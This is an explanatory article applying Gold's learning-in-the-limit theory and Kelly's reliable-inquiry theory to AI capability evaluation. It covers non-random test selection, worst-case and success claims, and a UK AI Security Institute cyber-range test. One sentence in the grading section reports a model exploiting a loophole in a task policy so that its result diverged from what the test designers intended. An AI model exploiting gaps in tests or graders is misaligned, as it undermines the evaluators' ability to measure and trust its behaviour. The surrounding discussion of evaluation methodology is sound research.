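# Can capability evaluations converge on a model's true abilities when the test inputs are not random?

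## What a capability evaluation tries to learn

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, e.g., whether it can add long numbers, repair a faulty program or break into a secured computer network. Developers and regulators use these tests when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and firms use them when considering whether to give it work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, i.e., standard sets of test questions. In all these uses, people draw a conclusion about a large number of tasks from a model's results on far fewer. Whether that conclusion is sound depends partly on how the tested tasks were selected.

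### Model, task, grader and score

The model is the system under test, typically a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer written requests. Its answers depend on both its training and the conditions under which it runs. Carro and colleagues list the conditions an evaluator should report: the settings that control how random the wording is, the tools the model can use, and the limits on computation. A "fixed model" is therefore one trained system under one unchanging set of conditions.

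Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with stated inputs and a stated criterion of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt, which can be a short program, another model or a person. Grading a sum only requires comparing two numbers, but grading an assistant that books flights requires checking that the reservation exists in the database, not just that the assistant reported a booking. Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task, as written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the one the test's designers had in mind. Theorists usually assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

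The score summarises the graded results, most often as the share of tasks passed. A model may pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, so a single trial per task can mislead. Some variation remains even with the randomness setting at zero, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for independent testers published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). One cause is how a provider's computers group incoming requests.

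### Capability as a property of a whole task family

A score describes a model's performance on the tasks it was given, but evaluators nearly always want to know something wider. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that evaluators should present their results as inferences about a capability, not as direct measurements of one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark could have included other questions. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to a plot caption in *New Report*,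 the announcement of that work by NIST, the US standards agency.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability mathematically. A task family T is the possibly infinite set of tasks that a claim is about. Each task t consists of a probability distribution over concrete prompts and a judging rule that turns the model's output into a graded response. If an evaluator repeatedly gave task t to a model f, the graded responses would follow a probability distribution. A capability is any quantity C_T(f) that depends only on the collection of these distributions for all tasks in T.

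If a task consists of one sum in ten equally likely wordings, a model that always gets the sum right in the same seven wordings and never in the other three has a success rate of 0.7 on that task. Wu and colleagues give a simpler arithmetic example, in which each task is a pair of whole numbers (a, b) with a single prompt asking for a + b and a judge that checks the answer. This family of tasks is infinite because there is no largest whole number.

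C_T(f) does not depend on which tests anyone has run. Two evaluators with entirely different records can be estimating the same quantity, and a failure on a task neither of them tried counts as much as a failure on one they both tried. The choice of T, however, matters a great deal. A model might solve nearly every sum of three-digit numbers and hardly any sum of fifty-digit numbers, and there is no point in asking which result is its real ability at addition. A "true ability" is the value of C_T(f) for a family T that the evaluator has named.

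Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, defines ability differently, as a hidden trait. The probability of a right answer rises with the trait and falls with the difficulty of the question. Jo and Wilson observe that under this theory two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they miss different questions. Such estimates can be efficient, but they depend on an assumption about how results on different tasks are related. Wu and colleagues define a capability without such an assumption, though they may well need one to estimate its value.

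### Four targets and one example

A capability claim describes a model's results over a whole family of tasks. Of the many possible claims, four come up repeatedly. Here p(t) is the probability that the model passes task t.

The average success rate is the mean of p(t) over the family. Jo and Wilson find that nearly all current benchmarks target it, mostly implicitly. The worst case is the lowest value of p(t) or, if an infinite family has no lowest value, the level that the lowest values approach. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report mean accuracy when they care about typical performance and worst-case statistics when they are assessing risk. The number of failures is the count of tasks the model gets wrong. It is the natural target for certifying that a model follows a rule everywhere or with only a few exceptions. Sometimes an evaluator mainly needs to know whether the model can ever succeed,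 i.e., whether p(t) is above zero for at least one task, as when the concern is that a model can break into a hardened network.

Similarly, a model can have very different success rates on a single task, depending on how success is defined. If a model passes 75% of its trials, the chance that it passes three out of three is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it passes at least one of the three is about 98%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

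Consider a fixed model and a family of 1,000 arithmetic tasks. Assume the model's answers involve no randomness, so it always gives the same answer to the same task. It solves 800 of the tasks and fails the other 200. The evaluator does not know these numbers and can only run black-box tests, which reveal the model's outputs but not its internal workings.

An evaluator with enough time can run all 1,000 tasks, but nobody can run an infinite family of tasks in full. Suppose the family contains every sum of two whole numbers, listed by the size of the total, and the model solves 800 tasks in each successive thousand. Three of the targets carry over. The average needs a further decision, because infinitely many tasks cannot have equal weights that add up to one. The evaluator can give the tasks unequal weights, e.g., according to how often users ask for each sum. Or the evaluator can go through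 the list in order and take the value that the share of solved tasks approaches as more tasks are included, which is 80% here. That value may change if the same tasks are listed in a different order.

| Target | 1,000 tasks | Infinite family |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80%, in the order of the list |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
| Number of failures | 200 | infinite |
| Does the model ever succeed? | yes | yes |

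### Who chooses the inputs

Suppose the evaluator has time for 100 of the 1,000 tasks. Since the model solves 800 and fails 200, the score on those 100 can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on who picks them.

In strict random sampling, a chance device such as a random number generator selects the test tasks, and each task has a known probability of being selected. Benchmarks are rarely built this way. Developers usually write or select the questions by judgement. Jo and Wilson remark that the resulting questions can be viewed as independent draws from a population that is only implicitly defined. That may be a reasonable way to analyse the data, but it doesn't describe how the questions were chosen.

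The evaluator may also choose each task based on earlier results, which is called adaptive selection. Computerised school examinations do this when they follow a right answer with a harder question. Wu and colleagues study testing procedures that allow adaptive selection and also let the evaluator try prompts from outside the family.

A red team's job is to make a system misbehave. Its members often proceed by trial and error until an attack succeeds, as Carro and colleagues describe. Their records contain many system failures because they were looking for them. Anthropic advises developers to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and to test new capabilities on tasks the system still struggles with. This is sensible engineering, but the resulting score doesn't measure average performance in everyday use.

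The remaining chooser is a hypothetical opponent who knows how the model does on every task, knows the evaluator's method, and arranges the tests to keep the evaluator's conclusions wrong. A method that succeeds against this opponent will succeed no matter who picks the tasks, including people who are merely careless, as long as they follow the same rules as the opponent.

### Two meanings of convergence

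Any finite record of tests leaves some room for error, so theorists ask what would happen if testing never stopped. A test stream is the endless sequence of tasks shown to the model, together with the graded results. A method is a rule that takes the part of the stream seen so far and returns an answer. For a yes-or-no claim, a method converges to the truth if its answer is always right from some test onwards. For a number such as the average success rate, it converges if, for any margin, however small, its estimates eventually stay within that margin of the true value.

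Nobody has to know when that moment has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) opens with the standard illustration, in which an ornithologist examines one raven after another. When she sees a first black raven, she conjectures that all ravens are black, and she gives up the conjecture only if she sees a raven of another colour. She is right from the start if every raven she will ever see is black, and otherwise she is right from the day she sees an exception. She therefore settles on the truth about the ravens she observes, though if they are all black she can never be certain that she has.

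Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, contrasts this with the stricter demand that a single number of observations, fixed in advance, be enough whatever the world is like. No method can meet that demand for the ravens, since the first exception may come after any number of black birds. Lin also makes explicit the ornithologist's assumption that she would eventually come across an exception if there is one. In testing, the equivalent is a complete stream, in which every task of the family eventually appears.

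The ornithologist's method converges on every sequence, meaning that it reaches the right answer on each sequence the background assumptions allow. E. Mark Gold built a mathematical theory of learning on this standard in 1967, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly later applied it to scientific hypotheses. Statisticians commonly ask for a weaker standard, almost-sure convergence, which allows a method to fail on some sequences if those sequences together have probability zero.

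If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads almost surely approaches one half, but it is possible for every toss to come up heads. The probability that the first n tosses are all heads is (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten tosses and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so an endless run of heads has probability zero, and on that run the share of heads stays at 1. The run is still possible, because every particular endless sequence of heads and tails has probability zero and one of them must occur. Other sequences also fail to approach one half. For example, if the pattern head, head, tail repeats forever, the share approaches two thirds. There are infinitely many sequences in which the share doesn't approach one half, but even together they have probability zero.

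The same holds for the model with 800 solved tasks if a chance device draws from the 1,000 with equal probabilities, returning each task to the pool after use. A hundred straight passes then have probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, roughly one in five billion. A developer who knows which tasks the model can solve can produce the same hundred passes without luck, and can keep producing passes indefinitely. "Probability zero" describes a sequence relative to a particular chance device, and a biased coin makes different sequences negligible than a fair one does. When people pick the inputs, the phrase has no definite meaning until somebody supplies the probabilities.

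Lin traces both ways of thinking to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce considered someone who predicts from past tides that the tide will always rise, and required that their method eventually correct any error it leads to. He also considered someone who estimates the share of white balls in an urn by drawing at random, and required only that a large enough sample very probably bring the estimate close to the truth. An evaluator who draws tasks at random is like the person drawing from the urn. What can an evaluator hope for when a red team, a developer or an opponent chooses the tasks instead? Does the answer depend on whether the evaluator wants to learn the average success rate, the worst case, the number of failures or whether the model ever succeeds?

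## Gold's model of learning from any sequence of data

Gold set out his theory in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). According to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (2007), he wanted a precise model of the ability to speak a language so that he could investigate how a machine might acquire it. He was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to talk, but his mathematics applies to any learner who receives endless data, in an order someone else chooses, and has to work out which of several known possibilities the data come from.

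### The game

In this theory a language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols. English, for example, could be the set of all grammatical English sentences. We can number all the strings over a fixed alphabet, so we can also treat a language as a set of whole numbers, which makes examples simpler.

The learner and the opponent both know a class of languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The opponent secretly picks one as the target and reveals data about it, one item at a time, forever. After each item, the learner guesses a language. A learner is any rule that turns the items seen so far into a guess, though Gold required the rule to be a computer program. The learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some item onwards, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies the target if it succeeds on every sequence the rules permit, and it identifies the class if it identifies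 every language in the class.

Shafer's (2021) lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, named after Gold's paper, give a sample round in which the learner is never told whether a guess is right. The first number shown is 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. When 18 appears, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, which also fit the next number, 60. Then 14 appears, and the learner switches to the even numbers. The next number, 1002, is also even, so the learner keeps that guess.

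If a class has only one language, the learner can succeed by always naming it, without looking at the data. The difficulty is finding one learner that succeeds on every language in a larger class. Gold also set no deadline, so the opponent can delay success as long as they like by presenting the data in an unhelpful order.

### Text and informant

Gold considered two kinds of data, text and informant. A text for a language is an infinite sequence that contains every string of the language at least once and no other strings. The strings may come in any order and repeat any number of times. An informant presents every string over the alphabet and labels each one as in the language (a positive example) or not in it (a negative example). A text contains only positive examples, which is roughly what young children hear.

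According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner can identify the class of context-sensitive languages from an informant, but no learner can identify even the class of regular languages from text. Regular languages are those a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise, and the context-sensitive languages are a far larger class that includes them.

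### Learning by enumeration

The simplest way to learn is to always guess the first language on the list that fits all the data so far. Take a class of four sets of positive whole numbers: L₁ contains all of them, L₂ the even numbers, L₃ the multiples of 3 and L₄ the multiples of 6. Suppose the target is L₄ and the data come from an informant.

| Item shown | Languages that still fit | Guess |
|---|---|---|
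| 12, in | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | L₁ |
| 5, not in | L₂, L₃, L₄ | L₂ |
| 8, not in | L₃, L₄ | L₃ |
| 9, not in | L₄ | L₄ |

The guess is correct from the fourth item onwards. With an informant, the same method works for any finite or infinite list of languages, provided the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given language. Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list. Each of these that differs from the target does so on at least one string, and the informant eventually shows that string with its label. Once the informant has ruled out all of these languages, the learner guesses the target and keeps that guess.

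With text, the method can get stuck on a wrong guess. If the opponent shows 12, 6, 30, 18 and further multiples of 6, the learner guesses L₁ every time, because every number it will see belongs to L₁. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* that this happens because a language containing the whole target and more comes earlier on the list, and no positive example can rule it out.

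For these four languages, reversing the list solves the problem. Suppose the target is now the even numbers, and the text begins 12, 6, 8, 10. The learner guesses L₄ after 12 and again after 6. Since 8 is in neither L₄ nor L₃, the learner then moves to L₂ and stays there. Any finite class can be identified from text in this way, because its smaller languages can always be listed before the larger ones that contain them, but an infinite class may have no such order.

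### Gold's theorem

The class of all finite sets of whole numbers has infinitely many members, but a learner can identify it from text by always guessing exactly the set of numbers seen so far. Once the opponent has shown every member of the target, the guess is correct and stays the same. If we add one infinite set to the class, such as the set of all whole numbers, this rule fails on the new set because its guesses are always finite. Gold proved that no learner can identify from text a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

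To see why, suppose some learner identifies every finite language, and let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be the members of the infinite language. The opponent can then build a sequence on which the learner fails.

1. The opponent shows a₁ over and over. Continued forever, this would be a text for {a₁}, so the learner must at some point guess {a₁}.
2. As soon as it does, the opponent switches to a₂ and repeats that. Continued forever, the whole sequence would now be a text for {a₁, a₂}, so the learner must at some point guess {a₁, a₂}.
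3. The opponent then switches to a₃, waits for the guess {a₁, a₂, a₃}, switches to a₄, and carries on in the same way.

Each stage ends after finitely many items, so every member of the infinite language eventually appears. Nothing else appears, so the complete sequence is a text for the infinite language. But on this text the learner keeps guessing different finite sets and never settles on one. A learner that identifies all the finite languages therefore fails to identify the infinite one. The argument places no limit on the learner's computing power, so a faster computer or a cleverer program would not help.

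The proof uses only the growing sets {a₁}, {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, a₂, a₃} and so on. No learner can learn even a class that contains just these sets and the infinite language. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) describes the general pattern as a chain of languages, each properly contained in the next, together with the union of them all. The languages in the chain may be infinite.

Shafer gives a second proof, which starts from the infinite language. If a learner identifies this language, there must be some finite sequence of its members, called a locking sequence, after which the learner will not change its guess, whatever further members it sees. Otherwise the opponent could keep making the learner change its guess while still presenting every member of the language, and the learner would never settle. If the opponent shows the locking sequence and then repeats its first item forever, the result is a text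 for a finite language, but the learner keeps guessing the infinite one. Shafer calls this error over-generalisation.

### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a class of languages from text exactly when every language L in the class has a telltale, a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risk of over-generalising, because no smaller language in the class fits the data.

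If the learner has to be a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists the members of each telltale, though it need not indicate when the list is complete. Lange and colleagues describe the learner that Angluin built on this condition. After n items, it runs the procedure for n steps and checks the first n languages. It guesses the first language that contains every item seen so far and whose telltale members listed so far are all among those items.

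This learner cannot stay on a wrong language forever. If a wrong language lacks some member of the target, that member eventually appears in the text and rules the language out. If it contains the whole target and more, some member of its telltale must lie outside the target, because the condition forbids a smaller language that contains the whole telltale. That member never appears in the text, so the learner drops the language once the procedure has listed that member.

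One class that meets the condition contains, for each positive whole number k, the set of multiples of k. The number k is a telltale for that set, since any set in the class that contains k also contains all of its multiples. The learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. On Shafer's sequence 6, 18, 60, 14, 1002, it guesses the multiples of 6 after each of the first three numbers and the even numbers after 14 and 1002.

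In another pair of examples from Shafer's notes, adding a single language makes an identifiable class unidentifiable. The first class consists of all sets that leave out exactly one positive whole number. A learner identifies it by guessing that the missing number is the smallest one not yet shown. Adding the set of all positive whole numbers makes identification impossible, because that set has no telltale. Any finite set T of positive whole numbers is also contained in a set that leaves out only one number, chosen from outside T.

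### What the opponent may not do

Gold's opponent can delay an awkward item for a million steps, repeat other items in the meantime, and choose each item after seeing the learner's latest guess. But the opponent must present only correct data, and the data must eventually be complete. A text must include every string of the target, and an informant must include every string with its label.

Without that second rule, the opponent would win easily. Suppose the class contains only two sets, the even numbers and the multiples of 6, and the opponent may leave numbers out. The opponent could then show only multiples of 6 forever. The sequence would be the same whichever set was the target, so the learner would make the same guesses in both cases and, however much data it saw, be wrong in at least one.

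### An application to capability evaluation

Gold's paper is about languages, but his model can also be applied to testing AI models. The simplest version assumes a fixed, deterministic AI model and a grader that makes no mistakes. The target is then the set of tasks the AI model solves, and the class contains every set the evaluator considers possible. This simple version no longer works if the AI model can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next, because the results can then contradict each other, which an informant's labels never do.

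Graded results resemble an informant, with passes and failures as the two labels. On a complete stream, an evaluator with a list of possible solved sets can learn by enumeration, regardless of who orders the tasks. For the family of 1,000 arithmetic tasks, the list can include every possible set because there are finitely many. An infinite family has more subsets than even an infinite list can hold, so the evaluator has to exclude most of them in advance, and the guarantee holds only if the model's true solved set is still on the list.

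Published successes alone resemble what Gold calls text. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model either solves every sum or solves exactly those in which both numbers have at most n digits, for some unknown n. With graded results, the evaluator can guess "every sum" until the first failure. After that, they take the failed sum whose longer number has the fewest digits and guess that n is one less than that number of digits. On a complete stream, this guess eventually becomes correct.

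If the developer publishes only the successes, these possibilities form the chain in Gold's proof. The developer can publish sums of one-digit numbers until the evaluator concludes that the limit is one digit, then add sums with two-digit numbers until the evaluator raises the limit to two, and so on. If the model solves every sum, the evaluator will never stop revising the limit. An evaluator who decides at some point to stick with "every sum" avoids this, but will be wrong about some model with a limit. A red team that records only its successful attacks creates the same problem, because its record is a text for the set of the model's failures.

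A test set that permanently omits some tasks breaks Gold's condition, even if every result is graded. Repeating a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions covers those questions completely but not the wider family they came from. Two models that agree on all 1,000 but differ on an omitted task will produce identical records. A long delay does no harm in theory, because a task that first appears at the millionth test still appears. In practice, evaluators run out of time or money and stop testing, and any task they have not reached by then is permanently omitted.

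### Why the learner may never know that it has finished

Like the ornithologist with her ravens, Gold's learner must eventually settle on the right answer but doesn't have to know when it has. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two languages, one containing all strings and the other only even-length strings. A learner that guesses "even length" until an odd-length string appears, and "all strings" from then on, identifies either language. If the target is the even-length language, the learner is right from the first item but never learns that it is right.

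*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a computer-checked treatment of the subject, links this to Gold's theorem by showing that the impossibility depends on the learner having no way to signal that it is done. Lange and colleagues add that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether a learner has reached its final guess.

Labelled data can sometimes make the learner certain. In the run with four languages above, the fourth item left only L₄. The same will happen with an informant for any finite class, since each wrong language eventually conflicts with some label. For an infinite class, it may never happen. An evaluator who correctly guesses "every sum" from the start, for example, can never be certain of it.

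Gold's model gives no grounds for growing more confident after a million passes, as many people would, because, as Shafer points out, it makes no difference whether an item has appeared once or a million times. Shafer gives the example of a colleague who orders pasta or soup every day and never salad. One naturally infers that the colleague won't order salad tomorrow either. Treating the absence of evidence as evidence in this way requires probabilities, and learning from text becomes much easier if the strings are chosen at random.

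### Generating new strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan revived Gold's model in 2024 by changing the learner's task. Large language models produce sentences, which they can do without identifying the language. In the new game, the opponent still picks a target from a known list of languages, all of them now infinite, and presents a text for it. After each item, the learner must produce a string that the opponent has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages (one whose members can be written in a list) and for every order of the data.

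They give an example where identification is impossible but generation is easy. The class contains sequences of whole numbers with equal gaps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Some start at a particular number, and others continue forever in both directions. No learner can identify this class from text, because the opponent can keep presenting smaller numbers, so the learner can never be sure whether the sequence has a first number. But a learner that has seen 3 and 11 can safely produce 19, 27, 35 and so on, because these belong to the target whatever its gap and starting point.

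In the general method, the learner at step t looks at the first t languages on the list and keeps those that contain every string shown so far. It then marks a remaining language as critical if every remaining language earlier on the list contains it. Each critical language is therefore contained in the one before it. The learner takes the last critical language and produces the first string in that language that has not yet appeared.

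This works because the target has some position on the list. Any earlier language that does not contain the whole target lacks one of the target's strings, which the opponent must eventually show. Once all such languages have been ruled out, the target is critical and remains so. When the learner has also looked far enough down the list to reach the target, the last critical language is the target or a subset of it, so everything the learner produces is valid, though the learner may never find out which language is the target.

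Suppose each possible set of tasks a model solves is infinite, and these sets can be arranged in a list. Then an evaluator who sees only the model's published successes can eventually name further tasks that it solves, and make no errors from then on. But these predictions don't reveal where the model fails.

They may also cover only a small part of what the model can do, because the method can move to ever smaller subsets of the target. Kleinberg and Wei proved in earlier work that a learner can always cover at least half of the target, measured by listing its strings in order and taking the share covered among the first n as n grows. Their paper *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that large gaps can remain despite this average. For some collections, any learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily long stretches of the target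 almost entirely uncovered.

Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, relax the rule that the opponent must show the whole target. Withholding part of it can make identification impossible, but generation remains possible as long as the opponent shows infinitely many strings. However, if the opponent reveals only a tiny share of the target, the share that a learner who eventually stops making mistakes was previously guaranteed to cover is also close to zero. Strauss and colleagues therefore allow mistakes to continue forever, provided their share of the output approaches zero. For example, a learner could err only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Their algorithm alternates between safe outputs and exploratory ones that may be wrong, and it covers nearly all of the target when the opponent reveals almost nothing.

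## Which capability claims can be settled on every sequence

Gold's learner has to identify the whole target, which for an evaluator would mean working out every task the model solves. Evaluators usually want to know less, such as whether the model ever succeeds or whether it never fails. The philosopher Kevin Kelly applied Gold's standard to single claims like these in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). He still required a method to reach the right answer on every sequence of data, and worked out which questions have such a method.

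### Streams, assumptions and an opponent

Kelly's inquirer gives a verdict on a claim after each item in an endless stream of data, such as a test stream. *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (Schulte, 2005) represents the inquirer's background assumptions as the set of all streams that could occur, given what the inquirer knows. *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) similarly represents a claim as the set of streams on which it is true. For example, "The model succeeds at least once" is the set of all test streams that contain a pass.

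If the model is fixed and deterministic, the grader makes no mistakes, and each task in an infinite family appears exactly once in the stream, then the number of failures in the stream equals the number of tasks the model fails. Without further assumptions, any infinite sequence of passes and failures is possible. No evaluator could then identify the full set of solved tasks, but they may still be able to answer a narrower question.

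To find out whether a capability claim can be settled on every sequence, Kelly imagines an opponent who, like Gold's, sees each of the evaluator's verdicts before choosing the next result. The opponent wins if the background assumptions allow the complete sequence of results and the verdicts never settle on the truth.

The opponent gains no advantage by making up the model's results as the game goes on, even though a real model is fixed before testing starts. The evaluator follows a definite rule, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out every verdict in advance and write down the whole stream before the first test. The passes in that stream make up a set of solved tasks, which is a possible model. So if the opponent can always win, every method fails on some fixed model, even when the tasks arrive in numerical order and nobody is trying to mislead the evaluator.

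### What it takes to settle a claim

Kelly and Schulte define several standards of success, each of which requires a method to succeed on every possible stream. Success on one particular stream would be trivial, because a method could return the right verdict for that stream without using the data.

A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations can prove it. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations can disprove it. "The model passes the first ten tasks" is both. A claim is verifiable exactly when its denial is refutable.

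According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joining verifiable claims with "or" always produces another verifiable claim, even if there are infinitely many of them. Joining them with "and" is guaranteed to do so only if there are finitely many. For example, if an evaluator has an infinite list of tasks and can verify any single pass, they can verify that a model passes at least one task, but not that it passes all of them, because they would never finish checking.

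A claim is decidable in the limit if some method settles on the correct verdict on every stream, even if no one can tell when it has settled. All verifiable claims are decidable in the limit, since the evaluator can answer "false" until the proof arrives and "true" from then on. All refutable claims are too, with the verdicts swapped. Kelly and Schulte also define a one-sided standard, verification in the limit, which requires the verdicts to settle on "true" if and only if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the verdicts may switch back and forth forever.

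The standard for numerical estimates is gradual convergence, which means that the estimate eventually stays within any given margin of the true value. An evaluator could also apply this standard to a yes-or-no claim by stating a degree of confidence that approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. That would be no easier than deciding the claim in the limit, because the evaluator could answer "true" whenever the confidence exceeded one half. For numbers, gradual convergence is more lenient than requiring the evaluator to eventually settle on the exact value, since an estimate can approach that value forever without equalling it.

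### Which questions are solvable in the limit

Kelly's book and the Stanford Encyclopedia both state a general test for questions whose possible answers exclude one another and cover every case. Some method solves such a question in the limit exactly when each answer is a countable disjunction of refutable claims, meaning a finite or infinite list of them joined by "or". For instance, "the model fails only finitely many tasks" means that it fails none, or at most one, or at most two, and so on. Each of these claims is refutable because one more failure than the stated number rules it out.

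Both halves of the theorem have short proofs. First, suppose that every answer breaks up into refutable claims. The evaluator puts the claims from all the answers into a single list and uses Gold's learning by enumeration, with claims in place of languages. After each test, the evaluator finds the earliest claim on the list that the data have not ruled out and gives the answer it belongs to. The data eventually rule out every false claim ahead of the first true one, and from then on the evaluator always gives the true claim's answer.

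For the other half, suppose some method solves the question, and let A be one of the answers. For each number n, consider the claim that the method returns A at every test from the nth onwards. This claim is refutable because, if it is false, the evaluator will eventually see the method return something else at the nth test or later. The method settles on A exactly when A is correct, so A is equivalent to the disjunction of these claims for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

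For a yes-or-no question, the "yes" cases and the "no" cases must both divide in this way. The table shows the results for four capability claims on an infinite family.

| Claim | Verifiable? | Refutable? | Decidable in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once | yes | no | yes |
| Never fails | no | yes | yes |
| Fails only finitely often | no | no | no |
| Has a long-run success rate of exactly zero | no | no | no |

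### "Succeeds at least once"

Consider the claim that the model can solve at least one task in the family. If the claim is true, a task the model can solve eventually appears, the model passes it, and the claim is certain from then on. No finite run of failures can refute the claim, because the model may solve the next task.

People who worry that a model could break into a hardened computer network have a claim of this kind in mind. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’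 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

A single successful run was enough to verify that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise this network. The other 11 runs are evidence of how reliably it does so, which is a separate claim. The success verifies the capability only under the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute tested the models without their cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. To verify that the model can compromise a network with active defenders, evaluators would need to see it succeed against one.

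GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, by contrast, did not show that it is unable to compromise the network. Thesis9 reports the AI Security Institute's comment that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompts. If each combination of prompt and budget counts as a separate task, the institute had tried only a few of a very large number of tasks. It also had evidence that the budget matters. In April 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected further gains beyond it.

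Chance also makes repeated failure hard to interpret. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt will fail twelve times in a row about 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). A pass still proves that the chance is above zero, but a model with some chance of success could fail forever on an unlucky stream. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do show that it was much less capable than its successors under similar conditions, but they don't show that it can never succeed.

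### What to conclude while the failures continue

An evaluator can answer "the model never succeeds" until a success appears, and then switch. This rule eventually settles on the truth on every sequence. Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, discusses the same rule for a physicist looking for a new particle, who assumes it doesn't exist until an experiment detects it.

Convergence alone does not favour the physicist's rule over some very odd ones. A method that ignores the first million results and then follows the rule also converges on every stream. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that a guarantee about the long run permits any behaviour in the short run. Schulte replies by adding further aims, such as changing one's verdict as few times as possible. The physicist's rule needs at most one change. An evaluator who begins with "it can succeed" before seeing a success can be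 forced to change twice. The opponent shows failures until the evaluator switches to "it never succeeds", which they must do at some point in case the failures go on forever, and then shows a success.

This argument concerns only whether verdicts are stable, not how much harm a wrong verdict could do. Someone deciding whether to release a model may reasonably treat a dangerous ability as possible long before anyone has demonstrated it, even if they expect to withdraw that verdict later.

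### "Never fails"

The claim that a model passes every task in a sequence is like the claim that all ravens are black. One failure refutes it, but no finite number of passes can prove it. An evaluator who answers "true" until the first failure and "false" afterwards will still eventually settle on the correct answer, whatever the sequence.

For a deterministic model this also covers the worst case, which is 0 if the model fails any task and 1 if it fails none. An evaluator can therefore settle the worst case in the limit, but can be certain of it only if the model fails a task. An evaluator who waits for proof before giving a verdict will never be wrong, but will also never reach a verdict if the model never fails.

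A claim that allows a fixed number of exceptions behaves the same way. "The model fails at most three tasks" is refutable, because a fourth failure rules it out. "The model fails exactly two tasks" is decidable in the limit, though neither verifiable nor refutable. The evaluator answers "true" whenever the number of failures so far is two, and "false" otherwise. That number can only go up, so the verdict changes at most twice.

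### "Fails only finitely often"

Without a fixed number, the claim is neither verifiable nor refutable, because after any finite record the failures may have ended or may go on forever.

Whether a model has only finitely many failures is not decidable in the limit either. The opponent shows passes until the evaluator answers "finitely many failures", then shows one failure and repeats this. If the evaluator eventually stops giving that answer, the opponent shows passes forever, so the model has only finitely many failures but the evaluator never returns to the correct answer. If the evaluator keeps giving that answer, the opponent keeps adding failures, so the model has infinitely many and the evaluator never settles on "infinitely many".

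An evaluator can meet the one-sided standard by answering "infinitely many" after each failure and "finitely many" after each pass. If the failures end, the verdict eventually stays at "finitely many", and if they don't, it returns to "infinitely many" infinitely often. But someone looking at the verdict at any given time cannot tell whether it will change again.

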